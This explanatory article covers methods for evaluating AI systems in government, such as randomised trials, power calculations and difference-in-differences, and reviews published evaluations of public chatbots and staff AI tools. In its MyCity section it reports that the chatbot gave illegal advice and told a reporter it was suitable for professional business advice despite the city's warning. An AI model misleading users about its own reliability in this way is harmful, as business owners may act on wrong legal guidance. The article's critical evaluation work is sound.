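Suppose a benefits agency introduces a chatbot in some of its local offices, and over the next year the share of satisfied claimants there rises from 62% to 70%. In the offices without a chatbot, the share also rises, from 60% to 65%, perhaps because the agency hired more staff everywhere. If the chatbot offices would have gained the same five percentage points anyway, the chatbot accounts for only three of their eight. Nobody can observe what those offices would have gained without the chatbot, so most of the work of an evaluation is making the assumption of an equal gain believable or avoiding the need for it.

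### The UK guidance and the 2026 Magenta Book

HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) is a guide to this problem for British officials. The government's Evaluation Task Force published it in December 2024, and an updated version followed in July 2025. Frontier Economics wrote it for the task force and the Department for Transport, according to the consultancy's *Analysing the impact of AI interventions in government*.

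The guidance tells evaluators to consider a randomised experiment first and to rule it out only if it is not feasible or appropriate. The next option is a quasi-experiment, which uses statistics to build a comparison group without random assignment. Theory-based methods, which test an explanation of how the change came about, suit systems that are introduced alongside many other changes or have unpredictable effects. The guidance also includes four invented evaluations with results, which are useful partly because readers can check their reasoning and see that it is sometimes flawed.

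The AI guidance supplements the Magenta Book, the British government's general manual on evaluation. The government revised the manual in May 2026 but did not replace the AI guidance, which the manual's official web page, HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book*, still listed alongside the new annexes in December 2026. The revised manual's new material on AI is about evaluators using AI in their own work, according to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026). Two new annexes are more relevant to anyone evaluating a public chatbot. One covers interventions that are still changing. Under the other, evaluators should fix their plans and calculate their sample sizes in advance.

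### Theory of change

For the invented chatbot, the agency might write a theory of change with four links between the chatbot and its effects, and a way to check each link.

| Link | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Claimants with a question use the chatbot | Chat logs, calls and office visits |
| It gives them the right answer | Caseworkers review a random sample of chats |
| They send in a complete application | Share of applications with missing documents |
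| They get paid sooner and are more satisfied | Payment records and a survey |

Tracking incomplete applications alongside satisfaction helps an agency interpret the effect of a chatbot for claimants. If satisfaction rises by three points but just as many applications arrive incomplete, the chatbot probably did not work in the way the agency expected. Claimants may just have liked its manner.

To write a good theory of change, evaluators need people who know the service, including some who expect the project to fail. HM Treasury suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which everyone assumes the system has gone wrong and proposes reasons. A theory of change is much less useful if it lists only the effects the team wants. The diagram for the guidance's chatbot example includes the risk that people who dislike AI will avoid the tool, but not the risk that it will mislead those who use it. The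 diagram is simplified, and a separate trial in the example checks accuracy, but an evaluator working from the diagram would have no reason to look for people who missed out on a benefit because of a wrong answer.

A theory of change also does not by itself provide a counterfactual. All four links could hold even if satisfaction would have risen just as much without the chatbot.

### Baselines, and tasks that nobody did before

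A baseline is a record of outcomes before the AI system came into use. Difference-in-differences, explained below, requires one. In a randomised trial a baseline is optional, but it makes the estimate more precise by accounting for some of the variation between people.

HM Treasury notes that outcomes can change before launch because people anticipate it, so the agency has to measure the baseline before that happens. If an office expecting a chatbot stops replacing staff who leave, waiting times will rise in the final months before launch, and the chatbot will look better than it is. A baseline taken from a single month is also risky, because agencies often send new tools to the offices that are doing worst, and an office that has just had an unusually bad month will probably improve whatever the agency does.

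AI makes baselines harder to collect when the old work involved judgement. An agency may know how many letters its clerks wrote, but not how many were clear or correct. The guidance recommends adapting existing record-keeping before launch to capture the data the evaluation will need, and reconstructing missing data afterwards where possible. For example, experts could mark 300 old letters from the files mixed with 300 new ones, without being told which are which.

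When an agency offers a new service, such as a chatbot that answers questions in Somali at midnight, it has no old error rate to compare with. There is still a counterfactual, because without the chatbot people with those questions waited until morning, asked a relative or gave up. The agency can therefore compare what happens to these people, such as whether they apply and get paid, instead of how well someone performs the task. A randomised group without the chatbot would provide this comparison even if nobody had collected data beforehand.

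### Randomising access, timing or encouragement

In a randomised trial, access to the system is assigned at random, so people with and without it are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. An agency can switch software on for one person and off for the next, so HM Treasury expects such trials to be feasible for AI more often than for something like a new building. It suggests randomising who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it.

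If an agency randomly chooses which claimants to offer a chatbot, it needs to measure outcomes for everyone in both groups, including people who never open it, perhaps because they dislike AI. Suppose 40% of the claimants who are offered the chatbot use it, and it raises their satisfaction by 7.5 points. Average satisfaction in the two groups will then differ by three points (0.4 × 7.5). Comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit of randomising, because people who choose a chatbot may be younger, have simpler cases or think better of the agency. The three-point difference is also the figure the agency needs when deciding whether to offer the chatbot, because it takes into account the people who won't use it.

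A trial that randomly assigns access to the chatbot would understate its effect if the chatbot's information also reached the group without access. Claimants may pass on what the chatbot told them, and caseworkers who learn a rule from it may use that knowledge to help people in the other group.

If the agency plans to give every office the chatbot eventually, it can randomise the order in which they receive it. Few people object to this, because nobody is left out permanently. But the effect has to appear before the last offices start using it. A three-month delay is long enough to measure calls and satisfaction, but probably too short to measure evictions.

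When everyone already has access to an AI system, evaluators can encourage a randomly chosen group to use it. Suppose a random half of claimants get a letter about a chatbot. Of these, 50% use it, compared with 30% of the others, and average satisfaction across everyone sent the letter is one point higher. The letter led 20 more people in every 100 to use the chatbot. If it affected satisfaction only by leading people to the chatbot, and put nobody off using it, the chatbot raised satisfaction among those 20 by an average of five points (1 / 0.20). If the letter also listed the documents that claimants need, it could have raised satisfaction directly, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that effect to the chatbot.

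### What a randomised trial can still get wrong

The guidance's first hypothetical case shows that randomising is not enough. A department uses AI to flag grant applications that look fraudulent. A random group of grant officers sees the flags, and the others do not. Each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers who see the flags reject 10%, and the others reject 5%. Rejected applicants in both groups appeal at the same rate and succeed equally often.

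HM Treasury concludes that the increase in rejections did not mean more legitimate applications were rejected, but the figures in the case suggest that it did. The guidance does not give the share of rejections that were successfully appealed, so suppose it is 4%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Overturned on appeal | 40 | 80 |

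The rate is the same, but there were twice as many rejections, so twice as many people were wrongly refused. This would be true at any rate above zero. The department may still decide that 960 more rejections that survived appeal are worth 40 more mistakes, but it should make that decision knowingly. The case's evaluators would have told it that there was no tradeoff to weigh.

The guidance does acknowledge that appeals miss some wrongful rejections, and it suggests having a third group of people check the decisions directly.

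The second case is about staff who write briefing notes for ministers. Staff with a language model take 3 hours 15 minutes per note and those without one take 4 hours 55 minutes, with almost identical quality scores (80% and 81%). An independent expert marks the notes without knowing who used the tool, which is a strength of the design. But both groups write about five notes each during the test. The trial therefore shows that the tool frees some time, but not that the department benefits from that time.

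### How many people a trial needs

Small effects need large trials. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a certain size if the effect is real. The usual conventions, which the textbook chapter *Power Analysis* sets out, are 80% power and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "satisfied", the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

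*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares satisfied without and with the chatbot. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The agency needs about 4,120 people per group to detect a rise from 60% to 63%, or roughly 4,200 with a common correction for yes-or-no data. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting a six-point rise would take about 1,000 per group, and detecting the one-point difference in the encouragement example would take more than 37,000.

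An agency that surveyed 500 people per group would miss a real three-point gain about five times in six. With samples that small, a difference must be about six points or more to be statistically significant, so any significant gain the agency reported would be at least double the true one. HM Treasury's new annex on transparency, *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research (TIGER)*, says every statistical analysis plan should include a power calculation, and warns that too small a study can lead a government to drop a policy that works.

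The agency needs an even larger sample if it randomises whole offices instead of people. Claimants at the same office share staff and queues, so their answers tend to be similar and each extra person adds less information. Helfrich's *Pre-Analysis Plans and RCT Design* gives the standard adjustment: multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per office and *ρ* measures how similar their answers are. With 200 people per office and a *ρ* of only 0.02, the multiplier is almost 5. The agency would then need about 21,000 people in each group, or 105 offices with the chatbot and 105 without, and few agencies have that many offices. Baseline data would reduce the required sample, but randomising individual claimants, where possible, would reduce it much more.

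### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is the calculation from the opening example. The evaluator takes the change in the group with the system and subtracts the change in the group without it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the chatbot | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| Offices without it | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Difference | 2 | 5 | **+3** |

The method assumes that both groups of offices would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. This assumption is called common trends. The offices do not have to start at the same level, because the method subtracts the original two-point gap.

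Earlier data can make the assumption more or less believable. Suppose satisfaction had been 59% in both groups a year before the baseline, so that the chatbot offices gained three points in the year before they had a chatbot and the others gained one. If the chatbot offices would have kept pulling ahead by two points a year anyway, the chatbot's effect would be one point instead of three. Similar past trends would support the assumption, but they cannot prove that the trends would have stayed similar.

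The assumption of common trends usually fails because somebody chose which offices would get the system first. A manager who volunteers for a chatbot may also be retraining staff and rewriting letters. An event during the study can also affect only one group, such as a factory closure that brings a rush of claims to three of its offices.

The method also needs more data than a trial because it combines four uncertain percentages instead of two. If each percentage came from a random sample of 2,000 claimants, the margin of error on the three-point estimate would be about plus or minus 4.2 points, so the data would be consistent with the chatbot having no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, the agency would need about 8,000 people in each of the four samples, and more after accounting for similarities among people in the same office.

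The guidance uses this method in its fourth case, in which patients with a chronic lung disease wear a device and AI warns their doctor when their condition seems to be getting worse. About 300 of England's 6,000 or so general practices volunteer for a pilot, and the rest get the system a year later. Since the volunteers may have sicker patients, the evaluators match each group of patients with similar groups elsewhere by age, sex, severity and features of the practice. They then compare changes over time and find 10% fewer hospital stays and 15% fewer flare-ups. Matching accounts for differences that appear in the records, so it would not help if the volunteering practices were also about to hire a specialist nurse. HM Treasury notes that the evaluators could have planned a randomised trial if someone had involved them before the launch.

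### Testing the guidance's chatbot case

Evaluators can use contribution analysis when there is no comparison group. They write a theory of change, collect evidence on each link, look for other explanations, and write an account of whether the intervention helped to produce the outcome. They then collect more evidence on the weakest parts of the account. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026) describes the result as "an evidenced line of reasoning rather than definitive proof". The method needs evidence that could have contradicted the account, and it fails when a rival explanation predicts the same evidence.

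In the guidance's third case, a department replaces a simple chatbot with one that runs on a large language model. The old chatbot matched words in a question to a list of links. Two months before the switch, the department had overhauled its website and added new information about its services. Users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 at the end of a chat, and ratings are higher for the new chatbot than for the old one. Calls to the help centre also fall. The evaluators conclude that the AI chatbot contributed to both changes and that the overhaul is unlikely to fully explain them.

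The case's best argument for crediting the AI is that satisfaction improved a little after the website overhaul and more after the new chatbot arrived. But nobody had updated the old chatbot with the website's new information, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from that information. Updating the old chatbot might have achieved part of the gain for much less money. The effect of the overhaul could also have been delayed, because people need time to get used to a new website. According to the case, improvements can take a while to appear.

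The ratings for each chatbot come only from people who chose to use it, and the two groups may differ. Suppose 300 of the old chatbot's 1,000 users are wary of AI and rate it 3 on average, while the other 700 rate it 4. The average is 3.7. If the 300 stop using the chatbot after reading a notice that it now uses AI, and the others still give it a 4, the average rises to 4.0 without anyone being more satisfied. In the guidance's case, a survey finds that very few users oppose AI in public services, which makes this explanation less likely. But the new chatbot may instead have attracted enthusiasts who rate it generously. Since users have to log in, the evaluators could have compared ratings from people who used both versions. That comparison would still have the other problems of satisfaction surveys, such as differences between people who reply and people who don't.

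Some of the other evidence could support the opposite conclusion. The average user has more conversations with the new chatbot, which the evaluators interpret as engagement, but people also come back when the first answer did not help. Calls may have fallen because fewer people needed the service that season, or because people believed a confident wrong answer and saw no reason to phone.

The final account also makes two claims that go beyond the evidence. The first is that the chatbot's humanlike conversation increased engagement. The evaluators had noted earlier that this idea might need more evidence, but they obtained only a survey in which about as many users preferred written guidance as preferred conversation. The second is that a higher proportion of users received the information they needed, which none of the listed data measure directly.

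The evaluators can conclude that the new chatbot plausibly helped, because outcomes improved at about the right time and dislike of AI does not seem to have been a big obstacle. The evaluators cannot say whether satisfaction would have risen without the chatbot. They also cannot say how much it helped or whether AI was better than an updated version of the old tool, and a finance ministry deciding whether to pay for the chatbot would need to know at least those two things.

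HM Treasury says the method was chosen because the people commissioning the evaluation wanted to understand the context and how the changes interacted. That is a good reason to add a contribution analysis to a trial, but it does little to justify skipping the trial. With a login system, the department could have randomly assigned half of its users to the AI chatbot and half to the old chatbot with updated information. It could then have surveyed a random sample of each half, including people who never used the chatbot, and counted each half's calls. About 4,200 survey replies per group would have been enough to detect a three-percentage-point difference in the share of satisfied users.

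If the department had already launched the chatbot for everyone, contribution analysis would be easier to defend. Weekly ratings from well before the overhaul until well after the launch would still strengthen it, because a sudden jump in the week of the launch would be hard to attribute to the website. However, the two months between the overhaul and the launch would provide only eight or nine weekly ratings for estimating the existing trend in satisfaction.

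### When the system changes during the study

All these methods assume that the intervention stays roughly the same, but AI systems often change as the agency edits their instructions, adds documents or switches to a newer model. HM Treasury's Magenta Book warns evaluators who use AI in their own work that developers often update models without notice, and an agency's chatbot can change in the same way. If one version raises satisfaction by five points for three months and its replacement raises it by one point for the next three, the study may report an average gain of three points, which neither version produced.

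According to the Magenta Book, experiments are less feasible when an intervention adapts over time. The AI guidance suggests evaluating in stages, with quick studies during small trials and pilots, a fuller evaluation after launch, and repeat evaluations when the system has changed substantially. Evaluators should also report which model the system used.

The annex by Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues (2026) in *Test and Learn* explains how to keep early testing rigorous. Before testing, the team writes its theory of change and agrees what results would lead it to continue, change course or stop. It records every change to the intervention so that it can match results to the version that produced them. It waits until the intervention is stable before running a formal impact evaluation. The annex uses the example of Building Choices, a programme to reduce reoffending, which staff first tried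 in three prisons and two probation regions. Interviews and monitoring data showed whether the screening tool picked the right people and why some dropped out, and a randomised trial followed.

Waiting for a stable version before evaluating works well for a programme that eventually stops changing. A chatbot built on another company's model may never stop changing, so waiting could become an excuse for never evaluating it. One solution is to freeze the version for the length of the trial, if the supplier's contract allows it. The result will be clear but may soon be out of date.

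Another option is to treat the continually updated chatbot as the intervention and permanently withhold it from a small random group. Each new version then has a comparison group from the same weeks. If 5% of claimants are in this group, the agency needs data on about 2,200 people in it and about 42,000 outside it to detect a three-percentage-point effect for each version. A national tax authority could collect that much data quickly from its records, but a small city could not. The agency would also have to offer the 5% another good way to get help, and stop the comparison if the chatbot proved clearly better for them.

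Evaluators may change the evaluation itself if they are open about it. The transparency annex describes an evaluation of employment support for people with health conditions. The evaluation's designers published their plan in advance, then amended it several times and explained each change. Evaluators can also write "what if" rules beforehand, such as reporting each half separately if the supplier replaces the model halfway through.

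### Effects that differ between groups

An average gain can hide harm to some people. Suppose the chatbot raises satisfaction by 4.5 points among the half of claimants who are fluent in the official language and by 1.5 points among the other half. A trial with 8,400 people could probably detect the average gain of three points, but it would need about 33,000 people to have the same chance of detecting the gap between the two halves. For a group that makes up 10% of claimants, a trial that sampled all claimants at the same rate would need 42,000 people per arm to detect a three-point gain in that group.

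HM Treasury therefore recommends recruiting extra people from small but important groups. If the agency recruits 4,200 people from the 10% group for each arm, it can study them properly without running a huge trial. It then has to give each of them less weight in the overall average, because the group makes up a larger share of the trial than of the population.

The Magenta Book is more cautious than the AI guidance, and notes that experiments are typically not strong at identifying different effects on subgroups. In training slides, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) advises treating subgroup comparisons as exploratory because most experiments have low power for them. If evaluators test 20 independent groups in which the system has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant result by luck. A sensible plan is to name one or two groups in advance, usually those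 with the most to lose, and to treat findings for any other group as ideas for the next study.

Evaluators can also mistake a lack of evidence for a difference for evidence that there is no difference. The lung disease pilot includes about 13,000 patients, and its evaluators find very similar effects in every subgroup they test. They carefully conclude that no evidence currently suggests a difference, but they go further when they write that this "suggests that the impact of the tool does not vary". Suppose 10% of patients normally go into hospital each year, and the system cuts this to 9%. In a subgroup of 1,300 patients compared with 1,300 matched patients, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points either way. A system that had no effect on those patients, or even made them somewhat worse off, could easily produce the same one-point drop.

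A study can also have plenty of power for one outcome and too little for another, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. The invented trial with 4,200 people per group is big enough for satisfaction, but it would need about 10,800 per group to detect a fall in wrongful refusals from 2% of claimants to 1.5%. The agency should arguably care more about wrongful refusals than about satisfaction.

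Evaluators can also group people by their attitudes to AI. They could ask people how they feel about AI before the trial starts, then see whether the offer of a chatbot helps sceptics less than others. They should not form the groups from answers given afterwards, because a good or bad experience with the chatbot will have changed some people's attitudes. If sceptics gain little, chat logs and interviews can help to explain why. The agency might find that sceptics never open the chatbot, so improving its answers will not help them, or that they use it but then phone to check its answers.

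## What have evaluations of AI in government measured and found?

Few published evaluations of AI in government have a comparison group. Most report what users or staff thought of a tool, how accurate its answers were, or how much time people believed it saved them.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the pages of the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, has been testing the chatbot since 2023, and the pilots are among the best documented.

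In 2023, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 people to try a prototype of GOV.UK Chat. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and a few presented false information as fact. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two later pilots, one on the web and one in the government's phone app.

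| | 2023 prototype | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Survey replies | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Found it useful | nearly 70% | – | 73% |
| Satisfied | just under 65% | – | 64% |

GDS gives these percentages for the app pilot but not for the web pilot, whose survey had many more replies. The app figures appear to come from the 45 replies, which would mean that 33 people found the chatbot useful and 29 were satisfied. With so few replies, the 64% satisfaction figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the people who replied were typical.

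Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, partly because the underlying models got better, but satisfaction was about the same in the app pilot as in 2023. The surveys are too small to rule out an effect of accuracy on satisfaction, but there is no sign in them that people noticed the improvement. Speed did affect satisfaction. When GDS asked 144 people for feedback on answers that arrived at different speeds, they were more satisfied with faster answers. An agency could therefore raise its satisfaction score by making its chatbot faster without improving its answers.

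The 90% accuracy figure comes from a fairly strict test. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for website content, and many of the answers that fail are incomplete rather than false. But the chatbot answers only 88% of the questions in its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, about 79% of all in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for evaluating the chatbot. Its answers should stick to government content, address the question, be accurate and include all the necessary details. The chatbot should also perform consistently and avoid inappropriate content. These criteria cover what the chatbot writes but not what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether a parent who asks about childcare support goes on to receive it.

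The evidence that the chatbot saves time is also limited. GDS did not compare the 2023 prototype with the website's search function, because its existing measures of search satisfaction were unsuitable. In the web pilot, 99 people each carried out five timed tasks, but GDS's summary does not report how long the tasks took, with or without the chatbot. It relies on users who said the chatbot had saved them time and, in some cases, a phone call. Call records would be an obvious check, since one aim of the chatbot is to reduce calls to government helplines.

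GDS made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and announced it in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those people were about 1.4% of the 563,000 registered users reported in Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, though GDS had not yet publicised the feature. In July, Government Digital Service (2026) wrote that thousands of people were using it to find information quickly and easily. These figures measure use and cover only people who have a smartphone and the app.

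LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance, tested the chatbot in May and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly told a person with £5,000 of bank interest that this alone did not require a tax return. But it also said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when they might. Asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, it answered with a confident "No", which would be wrong if other income took the person's total above £35,000. It then suggested checking the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would miss this.

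LITRG thought the chatbot was less accurate on tax than GDS's overall figure of 90%, though LITRG asked far fewer questions. Both could be right. For example, if a fifth of all questions were about tax and the chatbot got 70% of those and 95% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be 90%. GDS reports that tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so separate accuracy figures for each subject would be more useful than the average.

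### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, carried out the best-known evaluation of it by asking it basic questions about the law. The chatbot gave the illegal advice about tips and housing vouchers described earlier, wrongly said that shops could refuse cash, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

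The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city then added a warning not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The reporters also asked it one tenant lawyer's question twice, in his exact words, and both answers were very different from the one he had received.

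The journalists chose their own questions, so their tests cannot show what share of all answers was wrong. But the chatbot was meant for employers and failed to give the correct minimum wage, which any official could have checked before the launch. Shortly before the investigation came out, the city's commissioner for small business services told a panel that the chatbot "has garnered trust". If he was right, business owners were more likely to act on its mistakes.

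The city closed the chatbot to save money. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 to build and that the running costs were unclear. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Neither article gives the number of businesses that followed the chatbot's advice or of workers who lost tips as a result.

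### Chatbots in American states, and in Singapore

For *Uncovering the Results of AI Chatbot Use in the Public Sector*, Chen and Gasco-Hernandez (2025) interviewed officials and employees of 22 American state agencies. The effect on workload was unclear. According to a University at Albany summary, *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026), some agencies reported fewer calls and emails, while others saw demand move from one channel to another. An agency that counted only phone calls might therefore record a saving when people had switched to the chatbot or had started asking it questions they would not have phoned about.

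The agencies more consistently reported learning from the chat logs. The logs showed which questions people asked, which words they used and what was missing from the website, and several agencies rewrote pages as a result. The rewritten pages could help people who never open the chatbot, a benefit that a satisfaction rating at the end of a chat would not record.

Chen and Gasco-Hernandez's study has no direct evidence from citizens, and it found little evidence of long-term effects. Its findings may also apply poorly to newer systems, because an early version was presented in 2022, when few agencies could have had a chatbot that ran on a large language model.

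A newer Singapore government chatbot for official information was in public testing in August 2026. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that the government does not intend it to replace helplines or officers. The government does not appear to have published results yet.

### AI summaries in asylum cases

Britain's Home Office uses two generative AI tools in asylum decisions, one to summarise a claimant's case and the other to search policy and country information. In October 2026, the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group published the results of a six-month investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. It reports that officials do not tell claimants when they use AI to summarise a case, and that error rates in sample checks were higher than in the pilot. Between April and July, the department's experts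 checked just 0.3% of the summaries.

An agency may learn very little from so few checks. If the Home Office had produced 10,000 summaries, 0.3% would be 30. If 5% of all the summaries contained a serious mistake, a random sample of 30 would include none of those about one time in five, and the tool would appear to make no serious mistakes. The number of checks matters more than the percentage, so a department with a million summaries could learn a lot from checking 0.3% of them, which would be 3,000.

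A claimant who does not know about the summary also cannot point out that it is wrong. An appeal may still correct a bad decision, but the agency would have no record that AI had contributed to it unless someone compared the summary with the original interview.

### The British Copilot trials

Governments have run much larger trials of tools for their own staff, usually Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. From September to December 2024, the British government gave it to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). The first aim listed in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* was to find out whether AI could improve satisfaction at work.

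Two departments also published their own results. At the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, 3,549 staff took part in a six-month trial of Copilot and saved an average of 19 minutes a day. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 73% said the quality of their work had improved and 65% felt more fulfilled. But the trial covered central office staff and not those who work directly with the public, such as Jobcentre employees, so it had little chance of finding an effect on claimants.

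The Department for Business and Trade was more cautious about its results. It issued 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Volunteers probably like new technology more than their colleagues do. The evaluation had no counterfactual and relied mainly on diaries, for which the department reports a 32% response rate.

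Fudzilla's *UK government Copilot trial finds no productivity boost* (2025) reports that 72% of users in the trial were satisfied. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most saved some time, especially on written work, but that other tasks took longer. Copilot's work was sometimes not good enough, and staff sometimes took on extra tasks only because they had the tool. The department's report found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, and staff in a control group had not noticed colleagues with Copilot becoming more productive.

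That result shows that most users can be satisfied with a tool even when evaluators find no increase in what the department gets done. It does not rule out a real gain, since colleagues may not notice that someone finishes an email ten minutes sooner, and an evaluation without a counterfactual could miss the improvement.

### The Australian trial

Australia ran its Copilot trial in the first half of 2024. FST Media reports that over 7,600 staff took part, while iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports 5,765 licences. According to FST Media, 77% of staff were satisfied, 86% wanted to keep the tool, 69% said they worked faster and 61% said it improved their work.

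Two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times a week or less, and iTnews reports that it largely failed to meet their high expectations. The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* reports that more than 2,000 people gave feedback, but some questions had only a few hundred answers.

The Australian Treasury also calculated how much time Copilot would have to save to pay for itself. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* puts this at 13 minutes a week for a mid-level employee. The 26 minutes a day reported in Britain would be ten times as much over a five-day week. By this test almost any popular tool will look worthwhile, because a civil servant's time is expensive compared with a software licence. The Treasury's estimate assumes that the employee spends the saved time on more valuable work, which was the hardest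 thing for the evaluations to show.

### Japan's Gennai survey

Japan's Digital Agency has opened a trial of Gennai, its generative AI service for officials, to 180,000 of them. Its first survey had 6,439 replies. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), an AI-written summary of the agency's results, reports that 71.7% of respondents were satisfied and 54.4% felt they saved at least an hour a week. The agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week per user.

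Officials chose a range of time saved, and the agency generally counted the midpoint, so an answer of one to three hours would count as two. The agency used cautious values for answers with no upper limit and subtracted time for people who said their work now took longer. This is a sensible way to process the answers, but they are still guesses, since few officials know how long a document would have taken them without AI.

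Fewer than 4% of the officials who could take part in the trial replied to the survey. If the others saved no time, the average for all 180,000 would be about four minutes a week at most. The real average is probably higher, but the survey cannot show by how much, because enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

The 71.7% satisfaction figure is also hard to interpret because 31.2% of respondents said they hardly or never used Gennai. The two percentages add up to more than 100%, so either some officials are satisfied with a tool they barely use, or the agency calculated the percentages from different groups.

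Hours saved can also understate a benefit. In the comments, some officials said their work took longer with AI but that they could now aim for a higher standard. Others worried that work would move from colleagues who could not use AI to those who could. The agency plans a second survey in about January 2027, after introducing AI agents in October 2026.

### Why hours saved do not show a gain for citizens

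The Digital Agency hopes that better staff work will lead to better services for the public. For that to happen, staff have to really save the time they report saving, they have to spend it on work that affects the public, and that work has to be what was limiting the service.

Suppose 100 caseworkers each save 1.83 hours a week, and a benefit claim takes three hours of their time. If they spend all the saved time on claims, they can decide 61 more a week and clear a backlog of 3,000 in just under a year. If they spend it on longer reports, claimants wait as long as before. If most claims are waiting for medical evidence from doctors, more caseworker time will make little difference. Staff could report the same satisfaction and hours saved in all three cases.

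Some time savings put citizens at risk. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) report in *Fault Lines* that a British social worker used Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary had a completely different meaning from the original. She noticed, but if she had not read it, the person might not have received the right care plan, and a survey of time saved would have recorded a larger saving.

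Benefits to staff still matter. Overworked officials make mistakes and leave, so a tool that makes their jobs more bearable could eventually help the public too. Asking users is also a reasonable first step in evaluating an AI office assistant. But a government that wants to claim a gain for citizens has to measure something that happens to them, such as how long they wait or how many decisions are overturned on appeal.

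### Wisconsin's licences

Wisconsin's occupational licences come closer to this, because a licence lets someone start work. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools*, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) credit the licensing department's use of AI with shortening the wait for a licence, but they do not discuss what else changed while the number of licences rose by 35%. The department may have hired staff, simplified its forms or worked through an old backlog, any of which could have raised the number without AI.

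The number of licences is also a weak measure of waiting time. If applications rose by 40% and licences by 35%, the queue would have grown. A better measure would be the median number of days between a complete application and a decision, preferably compared with the median for licences the department still processed the old way. An evaluator would also want to know whether the department kept its standards, since licences exist partly to protect patients and customers from unqualified people.

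Sidhu and Merluzzi give no method for the estimate of $54 million in additional wages. Such estimates usually multiply the number of people by the working days each gained and a daily wage. For example, 18,000 people who each started 15 working days sooner and earned $200 a day would have gained $54 million.

The result depends on what people would have done while waiting. If half of those 18,000 would have earned $120 a day in another job, their gain would be only $80 a day, and the total would fall to $37.8 million. If AI saved five of the 15 days and other changes saved the rest, AI's share of that would be $12.6 million. That would still be a large benefit, and estimating it is far more useful than measuring how satisfied the licensing staff were. But nobody can tell whether $54 million is too high or too low without knowing the number of people, the days saved and the reason for the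 saving.

### The pattern across the evaluations

| System | Source of the evidence | Main measures | Result in citizens' lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Pilot users, assessors and an outside test | Usefulness, satisfaction, accuracy | None beyond users' own reports |
| MyCity | Journalists | Whether answers were legally correct | None |
| US state chatbots | Officials | Workload, communication, access | Officials' impressions only |
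| Home Office asylum tools | Campaigners | Errors and checks | None |
| Copilot and Gennai | Staff | Satisfaction, time, quality of work | None |
| Wisconsin licences | State figures | Licences issued, estimated wages | Yes, but AI's share is unknown |

Evaluators mostly measured opinions, answers and reported time, which were the easiest to collect. Only Wisconsin's figures describe a change in citizens' circumstances, and they lack a comparison that would separate the effect of AI from other causes. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note a similar gap in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*: studies of public chatbots concentrate on usability, satisfaction and task automation, and seldom examine long-term effects. Their own study also evaluates answers, comparing those of Portugal's government chatbot with those of a small model that a public body could run itself.

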